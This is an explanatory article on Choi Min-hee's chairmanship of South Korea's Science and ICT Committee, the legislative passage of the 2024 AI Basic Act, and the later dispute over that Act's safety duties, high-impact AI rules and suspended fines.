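# Choi Min-hee and the passage of South Korea's AI Basic Act

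## Choi Min-hee's career and the powers of a committee chair

Choi Min-hee (최민희, born 1960) is a South Korean politician of the Democratic Party. In June 2024 she became chair of the National Assembly's Science, ICT, Broadcasting and Communications Committee (the Science and ICT Committee), a post she held for the first half of the Assembly's four-year term. Under her, the committee merged 19 bills, including one by Choi, into the AI Basic Act, South Korea's framework law on artificial intelligence. The Act combines support for the industry with duties on companies. The Assembly passed it on 26 December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026.

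How much of such a law can be attributed to the committee chair depends on the chair's powers. In South Korea, chairs have a good deal of control over a bill's timing but fairly little over its wording.

### Career

Before entering politics, Choi worked as a journalist, campaigned for media reform and later worked in broadcasting regulation. In 2012 she entered the Assembly on the list of the Democratic United Party, a forerunner of today's Democratic Party. List seats go to parties in proportion to a separate national vote, so she had no constituency.

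Her later campaigns were all in Namyangju, a city just east of Seoul. She came second in the Namyangju C district in 2016, with 38.42% of the vote, and in the 2022 race for mayor, with 46.55%. In April 2024 she won the Namyangju A seat with 51.08%. Her work before politics had prepared her more for the committee's work on broadcasting than for its work on AI.

Choi became chair two months after that election. By law, the full Assembly elects each chair from among the committee's members, but Asia Economy's *Delays in Standing Committee Chair Allocation Every Time* explains that the parties decide by negotiation and custom who gets which committee. In 2024 they failed to agree. The Democratic Party, then in opposition, held 175 of the 300 seats, and the then president's People Power Party held 108. Daum's *Liberals select Assembly committee chairs as PPP boycott continues* reports that on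 10 June, three days after the legal deadline, the Democratic Party and smaller parties filled 11 chairs while the People Power Party boycotted the vote. The Science and ICT Committee was among the 11.

The quarrel was mostly about two other committees. One was the Legislation and Judiciary Committee, which reviews every bill before the final vote and is customarily chaired by the second-largest party. Daum's *Democratic Party takes key Assembly committee chair posts* (2024) quotes a People Power Party spokesperson as saying that the Democratic Party was breaking with both the law and tradition to protect its leader, Lee Jae-myung. The Democratic Party pointed to its election victory. Choi therefore began as an opposition chair elected without the governing party's participation.

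A chair serves two years, and the posts came up for renewal in mid-2026. By then the Democratic Party was in government, and talks between the parties had broken down again. 박 (2026) reported in *법사위 서영교·과방위 송기헌...민주당, 상임위원장 후보 11인 추천* that the Democratic Party nominated Song Ki-heon on 30 June to succeed Choi. The Assembly elected Song and the party's ten other candidates the same day. The People Power Party boycotted the Assembly until 21 July and took up its own chairs two days later, according to 유 (2026) in *성평등위 제외 상임위원장 모두 선출…후반기 국회 정상화*.

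### Why one committee handles both AI and broadcasting

The Assembly divides work among its committees by government body, and only indirectly by subject. Under Article 37 of the National Assembly Act, as amended to January 2022, the Science and ICT Committee covers the Ministry of Science and ICT, the Korea Communications Commission, which regulated broadcasters, and the Nuclear Safety and Security Commission. The committee handles AI bills because the science ministry is responsible for AI, and broadcasting bills because it covers the broadcasting regulator.

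The two halves overlap on online services. 서 (2026), in *과방위, 플랫폼·티빙·AI 현안 점검…이진숙 '회피 결의안' 공방도[종합]*, described a sitting chaired by Song on 8 September 2026, at which members questioned the head of the broadcasting regulator (by then a successor body with a wider name) about disinformation on large platforms. Only one of nine platforms had handed over its self-regulation policy. A vice minister of science took questions about a data leak at the streaming service Tving and about whether AI was destroying jobs. The committee had spent the morning arguing over a member who used to run the broadcasting regulator. The chair draws up the agenda, on which all these subjects compete for time.

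### How a bill reaches the committee

Either the government or lawmakers can introduce a bill. According to the Korea Legislation Research Institute (KLRI), a government bill goes through nine steps before it reaches the Assembly, including at least 20 days of public notice, a review of any new regulation, and cabinet approval. Lawmakers need only ten supporters to introduce a bill, which helps explain why many bills on one fashionable subject can pile up in a single committee.

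The Speaker, who presides over the Assembly, refers each bill to the committee responsible. The Speaker can also ask other interested committees for their opinions and set a deadline for them. The chair of the receiving committee does not take part in these decisions.

The chair first gives public notice of a bill, normally for at least ten days. The committee may not take up a bill for a new law until 20 days after receiving it, unless members vote that the matter is urgent. The chair then sets the agenda and date of each meeting, but must first consult the executive secretaries, one lead member from each party with at least 20 seats. In Choi's committee these were Kim Hyun for the Democratic Party and Choi Hyung-du for the People Power Party, according to Korea Pro's directory. After consulting them, the chair can go ahead even if the other party objects.

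It is harder for a chair to keep a bill off the agenda indefinitely. If the bill is still not on the agenda 30 days after the waiting period ends, it counts as introduced at the next meeting, unless the chair and the executive secretaries agree otherwise. A quarter of the members, or five in a committee of 20, can demand a meeting. If the chair refuses to open a meeting or move business along, an executive secretary from another party can take over the chair's role.

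### Hearings and the subcommittee

The full committee first hears what the bill is for and what its expert staff think of it, then holds a general discussion. For an entirely new law, it must also hold a hearing unless the members vote to skip it. A chair can choose the day, but the committee decides who speaks and for how long.

The bill goes to a subcommittee only after the general discussion, and the committee chair has much less influence there. The subcommittee has its own chair, elected by the committee, and meets on its own days. Its members must go through the text article by article. Lawmakers and officials can argue at this stage over a definition or the size of a fine, and a committee chair who wants a particular wording has to persuade them.

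If a related bill arrives after the subcommittee has started work, the chair may, after consulting the executive secretaries, send it directly to the subcommittee without the usual general discussion. Members can then examine it alongside the earlier bills.

The minority has one other way to slow the committee down. A third of the committee's members can request an agenda coordination committee, a panel of six that has up to 90 days to look for a compromise. Korea Pro's directory lists 11 Democratic Party members on the Science and ICT Committee, seven from the People Power Party, and one each from the Rebuilding Korea Party and the New Reform Party. A third of 20, rounded up, is seven, so the People Power Party has exactly enough members to trigger the procedure alone.

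That probably would not have gained it much. Half of the panel's six seats go to the largest party and half to everyone else, and a proposal needs four votes to pass. The chair picks the members, again after consultation. If one of the three outside seats goes to a small party that sides with the largest party, the two have the four votes they need and the panel can finish early.

### The committee alternative

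When several bills address the same subject, committee members usually write a single new text, called the committee alternative, to replace them all. The subcommittee usually drafts this text, and the full committee then adopts it as its own bill.

The committee decides not to send the original bills to the full Assembly, and they lapse unless at least 30 lawmakers ask within seven days for them to be sent there. The alternative does not have to go through a subject committee again, because a committee wrote it.

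Article 51 requires the chair to introduce any bill that a committee proposes. The chair's name therefore appears on every committee alternative, whoever drafted it and whatever the chair thought of it. Choi's name on an alternative is evidence that her committee adopted it while she was chair. Evidence of what she herself wanted has to come from the bills she sponsored as an individual member and from her statements.

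### The committee vote

The chair decides when to put a bill to the vote, within limits on how long the vote can be delayed. A decision requires more than half of the members to be present and more than half of those present to vote in favour. The Democratic Party held 11 of the 20 seats, so it could meet both conditions without any other party if all its members attended.

That majority, more than the chair's own authority, decides contested questions, so a chair from the majority party rarely has to overrule anyone. The majority can even change the agenda during a meeting. On 8 September 2026 the Democratic Party's executive secretary asked to add a resolution against a People Power Party member to the agenda, and the committee agreed by a show of hands, 12 to 5 (서, 2026, *과방위, '이진숙 본인 안건 회피' 결의안 의결…국민의힘 퇴장*). Song then opened the vote on the resolution, the People Power Party members walked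 out, and the resolution passed without objection.

Three-fifths of the committee, or of the whole Assembly, can also vote to put a stalled bill on a fast track. The bill then has up to 180 days in the subject committee, 90 in the Legislation and Judiciary Committee and 60 more before it must come up in the full Assembly, 330 in all. In Choi's committee, three-fifths meant 12 votes, one more than her party had. In July 2026, Kim (2026) reported calls to cut the 330 days to no more than 75.

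### From the judiciary committee to the official gazette

Every bill that clears its subject committee goes next to the Legislation and Judiciary Committee, which checks whether the bill conflicts with the constitution or other laws and whether its wording is accurate and clear. Asia Economy's *The Legislation and Judiciary Committee is the 'Senate'* explains that people call the committee's chair the speaker of an upper house because, in a parliament with only one chamber, the committee is the last to review a bill before the final vote. Parties have used this review to hold up bills they disliked on political grounds.

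In August 2021 the Assembly limited the judiciary committee's power to review bills. According to Oh, in *'National Assembly Act Amendment Bill' Passed in Plenary Session on 31st*, the reform confined the committee to checking legal consistency and wording and cut its time from 120 days to 60. If it exceeds that limit without good reason, the chair of the subject committee can ask the Speaker to advance the bill. If anyone objects, the request needs the support of three-fifths of the subject committee in a secret ballot. Choi had less reason than most to worry about this stage because her party had also taken control of the judiciary committee in June 2024.

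The Speaker, in consultation with the party leaders, controls what comes before the full Assembly, or plenary. The chair of the subject committee, or a member acting for the chair, reports on how the committee examined the bill and on the minority's views. Article 67 bars the chair from adding a personal opinion. The report may also contain little detail. Asia Economy's *100 Plenary Agenda Items, Rushed Through Like Overdue Homework* described a day with more than 100 items on which one speaker, with six bills left to present, read out the sponsors' names and referred everyone to the electronic board.

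After the Assembly passes a bill, the Speaker sends it to the government. The president can return it with objections within 15 days. Otherwise, the prime minister and the relevant ministers countersign it, the president signs it, and the government publishes the law in the official gazette.

The committee's work on the law continues after that. Ministries fill in the details of most laws by decree, and they must send each decree to the subject committee within ten days of making it. They must also send the draft of a presidential decree when they announce it to the public. If the committee finds that a presidential decree departs from the law, it reports to the Speaker. The full Assembly can then take the matter up with the government, which must act on the finding or explain why it has not.

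## How 19 bills became one law in December 2024

The previous Assembly had failed to pass an AI law. Its members introduced the first AI bill in July 2020, according to the OECD's *Basic Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They had introduced nine by the time their term ended on 29 May 2024, when all nine lapsed. There was talk that month of a last-minute deal between the parties, but they did not reach one.

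Lawmakers started again quickly. In an opinion of 31 October 2024, four civil-society groups listed the bills then pending. The earliest, by Ahn Cheol-soo of the People Power Party, was number 53 in the new Assembly's register. The old bills still served as a model. *Latest Legislative Trends in Korea Regarding AI* (2024), a survey by the Seoul law firm Lee & Ko, found that the new bills differed little from them in basic structure. The main open question for Choi Min-hee's committee was therefore how much to regulate.

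### The hearing of 24 September 2024

By late September ten AI bills were pending, and the Science and ICT Committee held a public hearing on them. The Korea Times' *First public hearing on AI law held in National Assembly* describes it as the new Assembly's first significant discussion of AI legislation. The People Power Party, then in government, put industry growth first, while the Democratic Party put more weight on safety, ethical principles and management systems. Companies complained that several ministries were each pursuing a separate AI policy.

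The experts disagreed along similar lines. Bae Kyung-hoon, the head of LG's AI research institute, wanted a minimal set of standards that the Assembly could amend as public debate continued. According to the Asia Business Daily's *Special Measures Needed Such as Personal Data Regulation Sandbox*, Bae said that companies had commercial reasons to behave well because their survival depended on customers' trust, and that LG already had a team attacking its own models to find weaknesses. He thought the law should target misuse of AI rather than the technology itself.

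Choi Kyung-jin, a law professor at Gachon University, also favoured a short law, with principles common to all sectors and separate rules for each, but the professor wanted three exemptions. Developers could train AI on original personal data in a secure setting. They could use copyrighted works without asking permission and pay modest compensation afterwards. A new licence would open up public data and make companies that trained AI on it responsible for any leak of personal information.

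Ko Hwan-gyeong, a lawyer, was more concerned with definitions. Ko worried that a loose definition of AI would make the law too broad, and that one inconsistent with foreign rules would make it hard to comply with both Korean and foreign rules.

Yoo Seung-ik, a research professor at Handong University and deputy director of the civic group People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy, thought the bills regulated too little. Yoo wanted the law to name who had to comply, what they had to do and where people harmed by AI could complain. Yoo also pointed out that the National Human Rights Commission had recommended an independent supervisor. The new National AI Committee, a policy body chaired by the president, was not one.

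Choi Min-hee urged members to combine the bills into one. The Korea Times reports no view from her on the question that divided the experts. Committees normally merge bills on the same subject, so her remark is better evidence that she wanted a law soon than of what she wanted in it.

### The party agreement and the committee votes

Seven weeks later, on 13 November, the policy chiefs of the two main parties agreed on the AI Basic Act. The committee's bill-review subcommittee approved a merged text on 21 November, and the full committee approved it on 26 November. According to Yulchon's *The National Assembly Passed the Framework Act on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the full committee's vote was unanimous.

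The Democratic Party did not need the People Power Party's votes at either stage, but it had reason to want that party's consent. President Yoon Suk Yeol could return a bill to the Assembly, which would then need a two-thirds majority to override him. The People Power Party could also have delayed the bill by requesting an agenda coordination committee.

The Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act and Mobile Phone Subsidy Law Abolition Bill* reports that the subcommittee left out a category of prohibited AI after companies complained of excessive regulation. It kept responsibilities for businesses that handle high-impact AI, meaning AI that can significantly affect life, physical safety or fundamental rights. Those who had asked for safety rules therefore got duties on companies, but without the outright bans that the industry had wanted to avoid.

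On the same day, the subcommittee voted to repeal a ten-year-old law on mobile phone subsidies. Both parties wanted the repeal too, but they disagreed over what should replace the law, whereas the AI bill caused no comparable dispute. Park Chung-kwon of the People Power Party complained that the committee had agreed to abolish regulations and then written stronger ones.

### Where the 19 bills came from

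Just before the committee merged the bills, their number rose from 11 on 28 October, by Lee & Ko's count, to 19 by 21 November.

Shin & Kim's *AI 기본법 제정안 국회 본회의 통과* (2024), a briefing by another Seoul law firm, sorts the 19 bills by sponsor. Opposition lawmakers had introduced 12, of which 11 came from the Democratic Party and one from Lee Hai-min of the smaller Rebuilding Korea Party. People Power Party lawmakers had introduced five. The other two were joint bills by Cho Seoung-lae of the Democratic Party and Lee In-seon of the People Power Party.

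The parties were closer than these figures suggest. Chung Dong-young, a Democrat, sponsored a bill focused on promoting the industry, while Jeong Jeom-sig of the People Power Party proposed safety duties for developers of very large models. Another Democrat, Kwon Chil-seung, proposed the only outright ban among the 11 bills in Lee & Ko's survey, and even that had exceptions, such as finding missing children or preventing a terrorist attack.

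Several parts of the final Act match parts of earlier bills. The table uses Lee & Ko for the 11 bills pending in October and Shin & Kim for Lee Hai-min's bill and the Act.

| Element | In the separate bills | In the Act |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on certain kinds of AI | Kwon Chil-seung's bill only | Left out |
| Risk management for models above a computing threshold | Jeong Jeom-sig's bill | Article 32 |
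| The term "high-impact AI" | Lee Hai-min's bill; most earlier bills had "AI in high-risk areas" | Articles 33 to 35, among others |
| Notices to users and labels on AI-generated output | Most bills | Article 31 |
| National AI Committee | Most bills | Article 7 |
| AI Safety Institute | Some bills | Article 12 |

Sponsors borrowed from each other and from the nine lapsed bills, so a match between the Act and a bill does not prove that the subcommittee copied that bill. The evidence of copying is strongest for Jeong's bill. Like the Act, it required developers of large models to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life and to set up a system for managing them. Both titles also refer to the development of AI and the creation of a foundation for trust, and the committee added little more than the word "basic".

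### Choi's own bill

Choi introduced her bill on 14 November, the day after the parties' agreement and a week before the subcommittee's vote. The bill, whose title translates as the Bill on Fostering the AI Industry and Creating a Foundation for Trust, had 11 sponsors, including Choi. According to a legislative digest by Shin & Kim (2024), the reasons given for the bill were that AI was changing industry, society and daily life, but the government had scattered its AI policies across ministries and programmes, which made a comprehensive policy difficult. The bill would therefore provide a legal basis for supporting the technology and the industry, along with measures to make AI trustworthy.

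The final Act meets those aims. To address scattered policy, Article 6 requires the science minister to draw up a plan with the other ministries every three years, and Article 7 establishes in law the National AI Committee, chaired by the president. Other articles support research, training data, data centres and small companies, and the Act's duties on businesses are meant to secure trust.

These provisions cannot be traced specifically to Choi's bill, however, because most of the bills pending in October already provided for the National AI Committee and nearly all included support for industry. Shin & Kim's digest outlines the articles of Lee Hai-min's bill but gives only the reasons for Choi's, so only the general aims of her bill can be compared with those of the Act. These aims agree, but nothing in the stated reasons is unique to her bill.

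The date is more important, because a bill introduced after the party leaders had settled the matter is unlikely to have changed the terms. Choi's bill had been before the Assembly for only seven days when the subcommittee voted. The usual wait is 20 days, so the committee presumably made an exception to merge it with the others.

Other lawmakers also submitted bills late. In the following week's digest, Shin & Kim (2024) listed a bill by Jung Hee-yong of the People Power Party and a joint bill by Cho and Lee In-seon, both of which the committee also merged. The digest also listed a bill by Sung Il-jong of the People Power Party, but that bill is not among the 19. Late bills like these probably helped their sponsors get their names on the law more than they influenced its contents.

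### Martial law and the judiciary review

On the night of 3 December, a week after the committee's vote, Yoon declared martial law. Within hours, lawmakers made their way into the Assembly and voted to lift it. On 14 December they impeached Yoon, which suspended him from office, and Prime Minister Han Duck-soo became acting president. The Legislation and Judiciary Committee took up the AI bill three days later.

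Members of both parties on the Judiciary Committee agreed that the law should pass quickly, according to The Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act Passes Judiciary Committee*. They still raised several objections to the text.

Kim Yong-min of the Democratic Party objected to the bill's scope. Article 4 exempts AI developed or used only for defence or national security, and a presidential decree is to specify which AI qualifies. Kim argued that this could exclude almost anything. He cited reports that the authorities had tracked lawmakers' locations during the martial law episode, and asked whether someone could use exempt AI in the same way. He suggested treating defence AI as high-impact AI instead. The science minister, Yoo Sang-im, replied that the bill was meant to be a basic law and that the Assembly could pass separate legislation on defence if needed.

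That answer had some logic, because a framework law cannot settle every sector's rules, but it did not address Kim's complaint. Until the Assembly passed a defence law, the government would decide by decree how much of its own AI was exempt from the Act.

Jeong Hyang-mi, head of the culture ministry's copyright bureau, asked the committee to make developers of generative AI disclose a list of their training data. Kim Hyun, the Democratic Party's lead member on Choi's committee, called this unacceptable and said copyright law could deal with the matter because the bill already deferred to special provisions in other laws. Yoo added that Han had settled the ministries' disagreement that morning and that Jeong had gone outside the chain of command. The committee passed the bill without the disclosure rule or the exemption for training on copyrighted works that Choi Kyung-jin had proposed in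 September, leaving both issues for later.

Park Jun-tae of the People Power Party objected to Article 40, which lets the Ministry of Science and ICT investigate suspected violations. He said the power had not been in the original bills and that a committee should not add new content when merging them. This was partly a complaint about procedure, and a fair one, since a power added during merging gets less scrutiny than one published in a bill months earlier. The newspaper reports no reply from the minister on this point.

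The judiciary committee approved the bill the same morning. Most of these objections went well beyond the narrow review that the 2021 reform had left to the committee. It could properly have asked for a tighter definition in Article 4, but rewriting the compromise on copyright or investigations would have been hard to reconcile with the reform.

### The final vote and why the bill survived the crisis

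After the review, The Asia Business Daily, in *Only the National Assembly Plenary Session Remains for the 'AI Basic Act'*, expected the full Assembly to vote on 30 December. The Assembly voted four days earlier, on 26 December. Choi Kyung-jin, in *Analyzing South Korea's Framework Act on the Development of AI*, described the support as overwhelming and bipartisan. The next day the Assembly impeached Han as well.

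The Ministry of Science and ICT expected the cabinet to approve the law early in 2025, and the government promulgated it on 21 January as Act No. 20676. By then the finance minister was acting president. The Act was to take effect on 22 January 2026, which gave the ministry time to write the decrees.

One explanation for the bill's survival is that the parties had finished negotiating before the crisis began. The dates support this well. The policy chiefs had agreed three weeks before martial law, and the subject committee had voted without dissent a week before it. The Asia Business Daily reported in November that the bill would probably pass by the end of the year, so the crisis hardly changed its timetable. By then, the main provisions were also in place. The bill banned no types of AI but imposed duties for high-impact AI.

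The text was also easy to agree on. Shin & Kim note that it left the scope of high-impact AI, and the standards and procedures for meeting the duties, largely to later decrees and guidelines. An industry official told The Asia Business Daily that there was little disagreement because the bill contained only basic content, but that companies would object if later policies turned into regulation.

But an early agreement did not guarantee passage. A deal discussed in May 2024 had failed because the Assembly ran out of time, and in December the legislation still needed a place on the agenda while lawmakers were occupied with an impeachment.

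The early agreement explains most of what happened, and the parties had enough reason to pass the bill even without wanting to show that the Assembly was working. That wish may still have protected the bill from delay, since it was an agreed bill on a popular subject. The earlier date for the final vote is consistent with this, but the evidence is thin. In the published account, judiciary committee members called for speed without linking it to the crisis, and speakers at the September hearing had already warned that delay would hurt South Korea's competitiveness.

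### How much of the result was Choi's

Choi's clearest contribution was to keep the bill moving. Her committee held the hearing within four months of the new Assembly's first sitting, and she used it to call for a single bill. Once the subcommittee had a text, the full committee approved it in five days. If it had waited two more weeks, the vote would have fallen during the martial law crisis, when getting both parties to meet was much harder. The timing was partly luck, since no one could have foreseen the crisis.

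Even so, Choi did not control the pace alone. The subcommittee voted eight days after the policy chiefs' agreement and nearly two months after the hearing, which suggests that the committee was waiting for the party leaders. The leaders deserve most of the credit for the timing. A chair who opposed the bill could have slowed it, but a chair from the majority party would have had trouble holding out against an agreement her own leaders had made.

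The sponsors of the earlier bills and the subcommittee deserve much more credit for the law's content than Choi does. Jeong, from the rival party, had proposed the duties for large models and nearly all of the law's title months before Choi introduced a bill. The subcommittee left out Kwon's ban. Choi may have influenced such choices in private, but her public record on the legislation consists of a call to merge the proposals and a late bill whose stated aims almost everyone shared.

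## The Act's safety duties and the dispute over delaying them

The November 2024 compromise left companies with duties but no bans. Most of the duties are in Articles 31 to 36 of the Act. They apply to businesses that develop and provide AI, and to businesses that use someone else's AI to offer products or services.

The table follows Shin & Kim's *National Assembly passes the AI Basic Act* (2024) and *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*, a guide by the international law firm DLA Piper.

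| Article | What a company must do | What happens if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 31(1) | Tell users in advance that a product or service uses high-impact or generative AI | Fine |
| 31(2) and (3) | Label the output of generative AI and clearly mark realistic fakes | Investigation, then an order |
| 32 | For models above a computing threshold: identify, assess and reduce risks, run a risk management system and report to the ministry | Investigation, then an order |
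| 33 | Check before release whether its AI is high-impact | No separate penalty |
| 34 | For high-impact AI: manage risks, explain results, protect users, provide human oversight and keep records | Investigation, then an order |
| 35 | For high-impact AI: try to assess the effect on fundamental rights | No separate penalty |
| 36 | For foreign companies above a certain size: appoint a representative in South Korea | Fine |

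The maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000. Under Article 40, the Ministry of Science and ICT can investigate when it learns of a possible violation or receives a complaint. It can then order the company to stop or correct the violation, and fine it for ignoring the order. Oddly, a company that fails to tell customers about its AI can be fined immediately, while one that releases a medical system without a risk plan first gets an order and a chance to comply.

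### Which systems the stricter duties cover

The Act leaves the computing threshold in Article 32 to a decree. The ministry's draft of September 2025 set it at 10^26 floating-point operations, according to Lee (2026), in *South Korea's AI Basic Act*, a paper for the Stimson Center. The threshold counts all the floating-point operations, or single arithmetic steps, used to train a model. (Lee gives the figure as operations per second, but that unit measures a computer's speed.) DLA Piper explains that a system above the threshold falls under Article 32 only if it also uses cutting-edge technology and poses a risk that could significantly affect users' safety and fundamental rights.

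Whether a system counts as high-impact AI depends on what it does, regardless of its size. Article 2 lists the fields that count, including energy, drinking water, health care, medical devices, nuclear safety, transport, biometric analysis in criminal investigations, hiring and loan assessment. The system's effect must also be significant. Under the draft decree, the ministry would judge significance by how widely people use the system, how severe and frequent the risks to fundamental rights are, and the particular features of the use. The draft also required companies to publish their risk plans, user protection measures and the contact details of the person in charge.

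Lee Hae-min of the Rebuilding Korea Party proposed the term "high-impact AI" in place of "high-risk AI". In The Asia Business Daily's *Rep. Lee Haemin, who proposed 'High-Impact AI', says "Regulation must be practical"*, Lee said that the two terms covered much the same industries, but that a law about impact could protect people affected by a system they never use, such as a celebrity whose voice a company used to train a voice model.

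Park (2026), in *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul*, traces the term to a Canadian AI bill that lapsed in January 2025, eleven days after South Korea's Act passed. Park, a law professor at Seoul National University, also argues that the ministry undid much of the idea behind it when it wrote the detailed rules. The Act was meant to protect affected people from developers and from the businesses that deploy AI, but the ministry's rules mainly protect "users", who can include those businesses. If Park is right, a developer has to protect a bank that runs its system, while the loan applicant, the kind of person Lee Hae-min had in mind, gets less protection.

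### Example: a company that sells loan-screening AI

Suppose a South Korean company sells a bank software that scores loan applicants. Before releasing the software, the company must check whether it is high-impact AI. It probably is, because Article 2 lists loan assessment. If the company is unsure, it can ask the science minister to confirm.

The company must then tell its users, in this case the bank, that the product relies on high-impact AI. The bank in turn has to tell applicants, provided the law treats it as a business offering a service with AI. Article 34 requires the company to:

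- make and follow a plan for managing risks
- have a way to explain the system, including an overview of its training data
- make and follow a plan to protect users
- ensure that people supervise the system
- keep records of these measures

It should also try to assess the software's effect on fundamental rights. This could help it win public contracts, because public bodies must give priority to high-impact systems that have had such an assessment. The labelling rules do not apply, since the software produces a score and no text or images. Article 32 would apply only if the model passed the computing threshold, which is unlikely.

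The ministry can fine the company up to 30 million won if it gives no notice. If nobody supervises the software, the ministry can investigate, order the company to fix the problem, and fine it up to the same amount if it refuses. There is no penalty if the company never assesses the effect on rights. The company pays no fines while the ministry's suspension of them lasts.

A rejected applicant can ask for an explanation under Article 3, as far as technically and reasonably possible. But Jeong Jun-hwa, a researcher at the National Assembly Research Service, said in November 2026 that the Act did not deal adequately with damages or with how victims could get redress, according to 김 (2026), in *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*.

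A lender that builds its own software might escape these duties. At the same seminar, Kang Ji-won of the law firm Bae, Kim & Lee pointed out that the Act's definitions depend on "providing" AI. The lender could argue that it provides loans and uses the AI only internally, so it is neither a developer nor a business offering AI services. Applicants might then never learn that AI had scored them, which would make it hard for them to contest the result. Kang did not say this reading was correct, but wanted the government to rule it out.

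### Three meanings of "grace period"

In the dispute over these duties, people used "grace period" for three different things.

The Ministry of Science and ICT (2024) used it for the year between the Act's promulgation and its entry into force on 22 January 2026. Companies had no duties under the Act during that year.

Industry wanted a longer delay for the regulatory articles alone. This would have let the government start funding research and data centres in January 2026, while companies would have had no duties for another few years.

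The government eventually suspended the fines. Under this arrangement the duties apply in full, but a company that breaks them does not pay.

### The campaign for a delay

The Korea Internet Corporations Association began its campaign five days after the Assembly passed the Act. Its research institute argued in a paper that the Act, which was meant to promote the industry, might hold it back (The Asia Business Daily, *Concerns Over AI Basic Act's Ambiguous Regulations Hindering Industry Development*).

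On 25 February 2025 the association's chairman, Park Seong-ho, made the argument at a hearing of Choi Min-hee's committee. The Asia Business Daily's *Now is the Korean AI Golden Time* reports that Park wanted the promotion articles to take effect first and the regulatory ones to follow in stages, after a grace period of two to three years. Park said that South Korea would be the first country to apply such a law in full, and that starting with the regulations could heavily burden the whole industry.

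Park also had narrower complaints. The Act left little room to exempt products from its notice and labeling requirements, so Park asked the ministry to create exemptions by decree. Article 40 let officials visit a company and inspect its books based only on a complaint, and critics feared that competitors could abuse this. The ministry had promised to use the power as little as possible. Choi Kyung-jin, the law professor from the September 2024 hearing, said the problem was that terms such as "high-impact" and "significant impact" were unclear.

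A delay would not have solved most of these problems. It would have given the ministry two more years to write clearer rules, but the terms would still have been vague in 2028 if the ministry had not used that time well. The complaint about inspections could be resolved without a delay, and by April the ministry was planning exceptions to Article 40, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Government to Ease 'Fact-Finding Investigation' Clause in AI Basic Act*.

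According to Lee's Stimson Center paper, at least one lawmaker proposed delaying implementation until January 2029. That would have given companies three extra years, the most the association had asked for. The Assembly did not adopt the delay, and the Act took effect on schedule.

### The suspension of fines

The government settled on a smaller concession. According to Yoo (2025), in *South Korea science minister nominee backs delaying AI law's fine provision*, Bae Kyung-hoon, the nominee for science minister, said at his confirmation hearing on 14 July 2025 that he supported revising the Act to suspend the fines. This was consistent with his call for minimal standards at the September 2024 hearing.

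The ministry had promised a draft decree by the end of June but did not publish it until 8 September, when it also mentioned a possible grace period. In an updated draft of 12 November, the ministry said it would impose no fines for at least a year after the Act took effect. Lee attributes the decision to companies' requests for more time and to delays in the EU's own AI law.

The suspension met only a small part of the industry's demand. A $20,000 fine hardly matters to a large company. Assessing systems, writing plans and keeping records costs more, and companies have had to do this work since January 2026. Start-ups have the fewest lawyers to help them. In December 2025 the industry group Startup Alliance surveyed 101 South Korean AI start-ups, and 98% said they were not ready to comply. The sample was small and the respondents stood to benefit from more time, but the result is believable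 because the ministry had not yet issued the final decree.

### Choi's statements on regulation and delay

The Korea Times reported that Choi called for a single bill at the hearing of 24 September 2024. Neither that call nor the stated aims of her own bill show how strict she thought the duties should be or when they should start.

The Asia Business Daily quotes Park, Choi Kyung-jin and the minister on delay at the February 2025 hearing, but does not quote Choi Min-hee on it. Her position can't be inferred from the association's request to her committee, or from the suspension of fines that a government of her own party introduced. Her committee's unanimous vote in November 2024 is weak evidence of any one member's view on a particular duty, because it covered a whole package that the party leaders had agreed.

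### The case that the Act protects people too little

In October 2024, four civil-society groups submitted an opinion on the 11 bills then pending. Several of their criticisms still apply to the Act.

The groups wanted the law to ban some uses of AI, as the EU does. Their examples included social scoring, databases of faces collected from the internet and systems that predict crime. Some people argued it was too early for bans. The groups answered that companies would resist a ban more strongly once they had built the products, and that letting them invest in something the state might later prohibit did not help them.

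Lee Hae-min replied to this criticism in late November 2024, saying that regulation must be practical and that "you cannot regulate imagination." Lee saw a basic law as a framework that more specific laws could follow. This is a fair argument against banning systems that nobody has built, but it does not address the groups' examples, since one of them, the American company Clearview AI, had already built such a database of faces.

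The groups also said that companies would ignore duties that carried no penalties. The ministry answered that penalties needed a social consensus and that regulation should be minimal while AI was still new. The groups asked why the other provisions did not need a consensus too. They got part of what they wanted, because the final Act has fines and corrective orders, but the fines are low and the ministry has suspended them.

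Their most far-sighted criticism concerned definitions. They asked whether a hospital that uses AI to diagnose a patient is a business with duties or a user with protections, and what the patient is. Only one of the 11 bills, by Hwang Hee of the Democratic Party, gave users of high-risk AI the right to demand an explanation, to object and to refuse. The Act kept a right to an explanation and extended it to affected people. The question about the hospital is still open, and Kang's example of the lender in 2026 raises much the same problem.

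### The case that the Act burdens industry

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, criticised the Act from the other side. Its report *통합적 접근의 명암* (Kim and Omaar, 2025) praised the Act's support for data, skills and industrial clusters but argued that the regulatory part misjudged the risks of AI.

ITIF wanted the Assembly to drop the computing threshold, because training computation does not reliably predict how dangerous a system is. The AI Safety Institute could instead test systems after release and publish the results. ITIF also opposed compulsory labels because people can remove watermarks, rules differ between countries, and a label does not address the harm a fake causes. It preferred voluntary standards for recording where content came from, along with specific rules on problems such as online harassment. For high-impact AI, it wanted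 ministries to set measurable results for each sector in place of self-assessments and documents.

The computation threshold is a first filter, since a large model must also meet the two other conditions before Article 32 applies. This weakens the objection to the threshold. Testing after release would come too late for some risks that developers can find during training, and the Act could require checks at both stages.

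ITIF's criticism of the Act's paperwork is stronger, and some critics on the other side share it. Lee reports complaints that the duties focus on process and do little to make AI systems safe. Human rights lawyers say that labels do not protect victims of impersonation or fraud. If someone uses AI to turn a photograph into a sexual image, the Act requires a label, while a separate law on sexual violence punishes making such an image with intent to distribute it.

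The two sides draw opposite conclusions from this. ITIF would remove duties and give companies warnings before fines. Lee would raise the fines, phase them in and not extend the suspension. Min also considered the law too weak in *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*, an opinion piece on the September 2025 draft decree. The low maximum fine supports Lee and Min on enforcement, but higher fines would be hard to justify until companies can tell which duties apply to them.

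### Enforcement in late 2026

Many companies still cannot tell how the Act applies to them. *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전* (조, 2026) reports that the ministry's help desk had received 461 online queries about the Act by September 2026, including 212 about transparency and 117 about high-impact AI.

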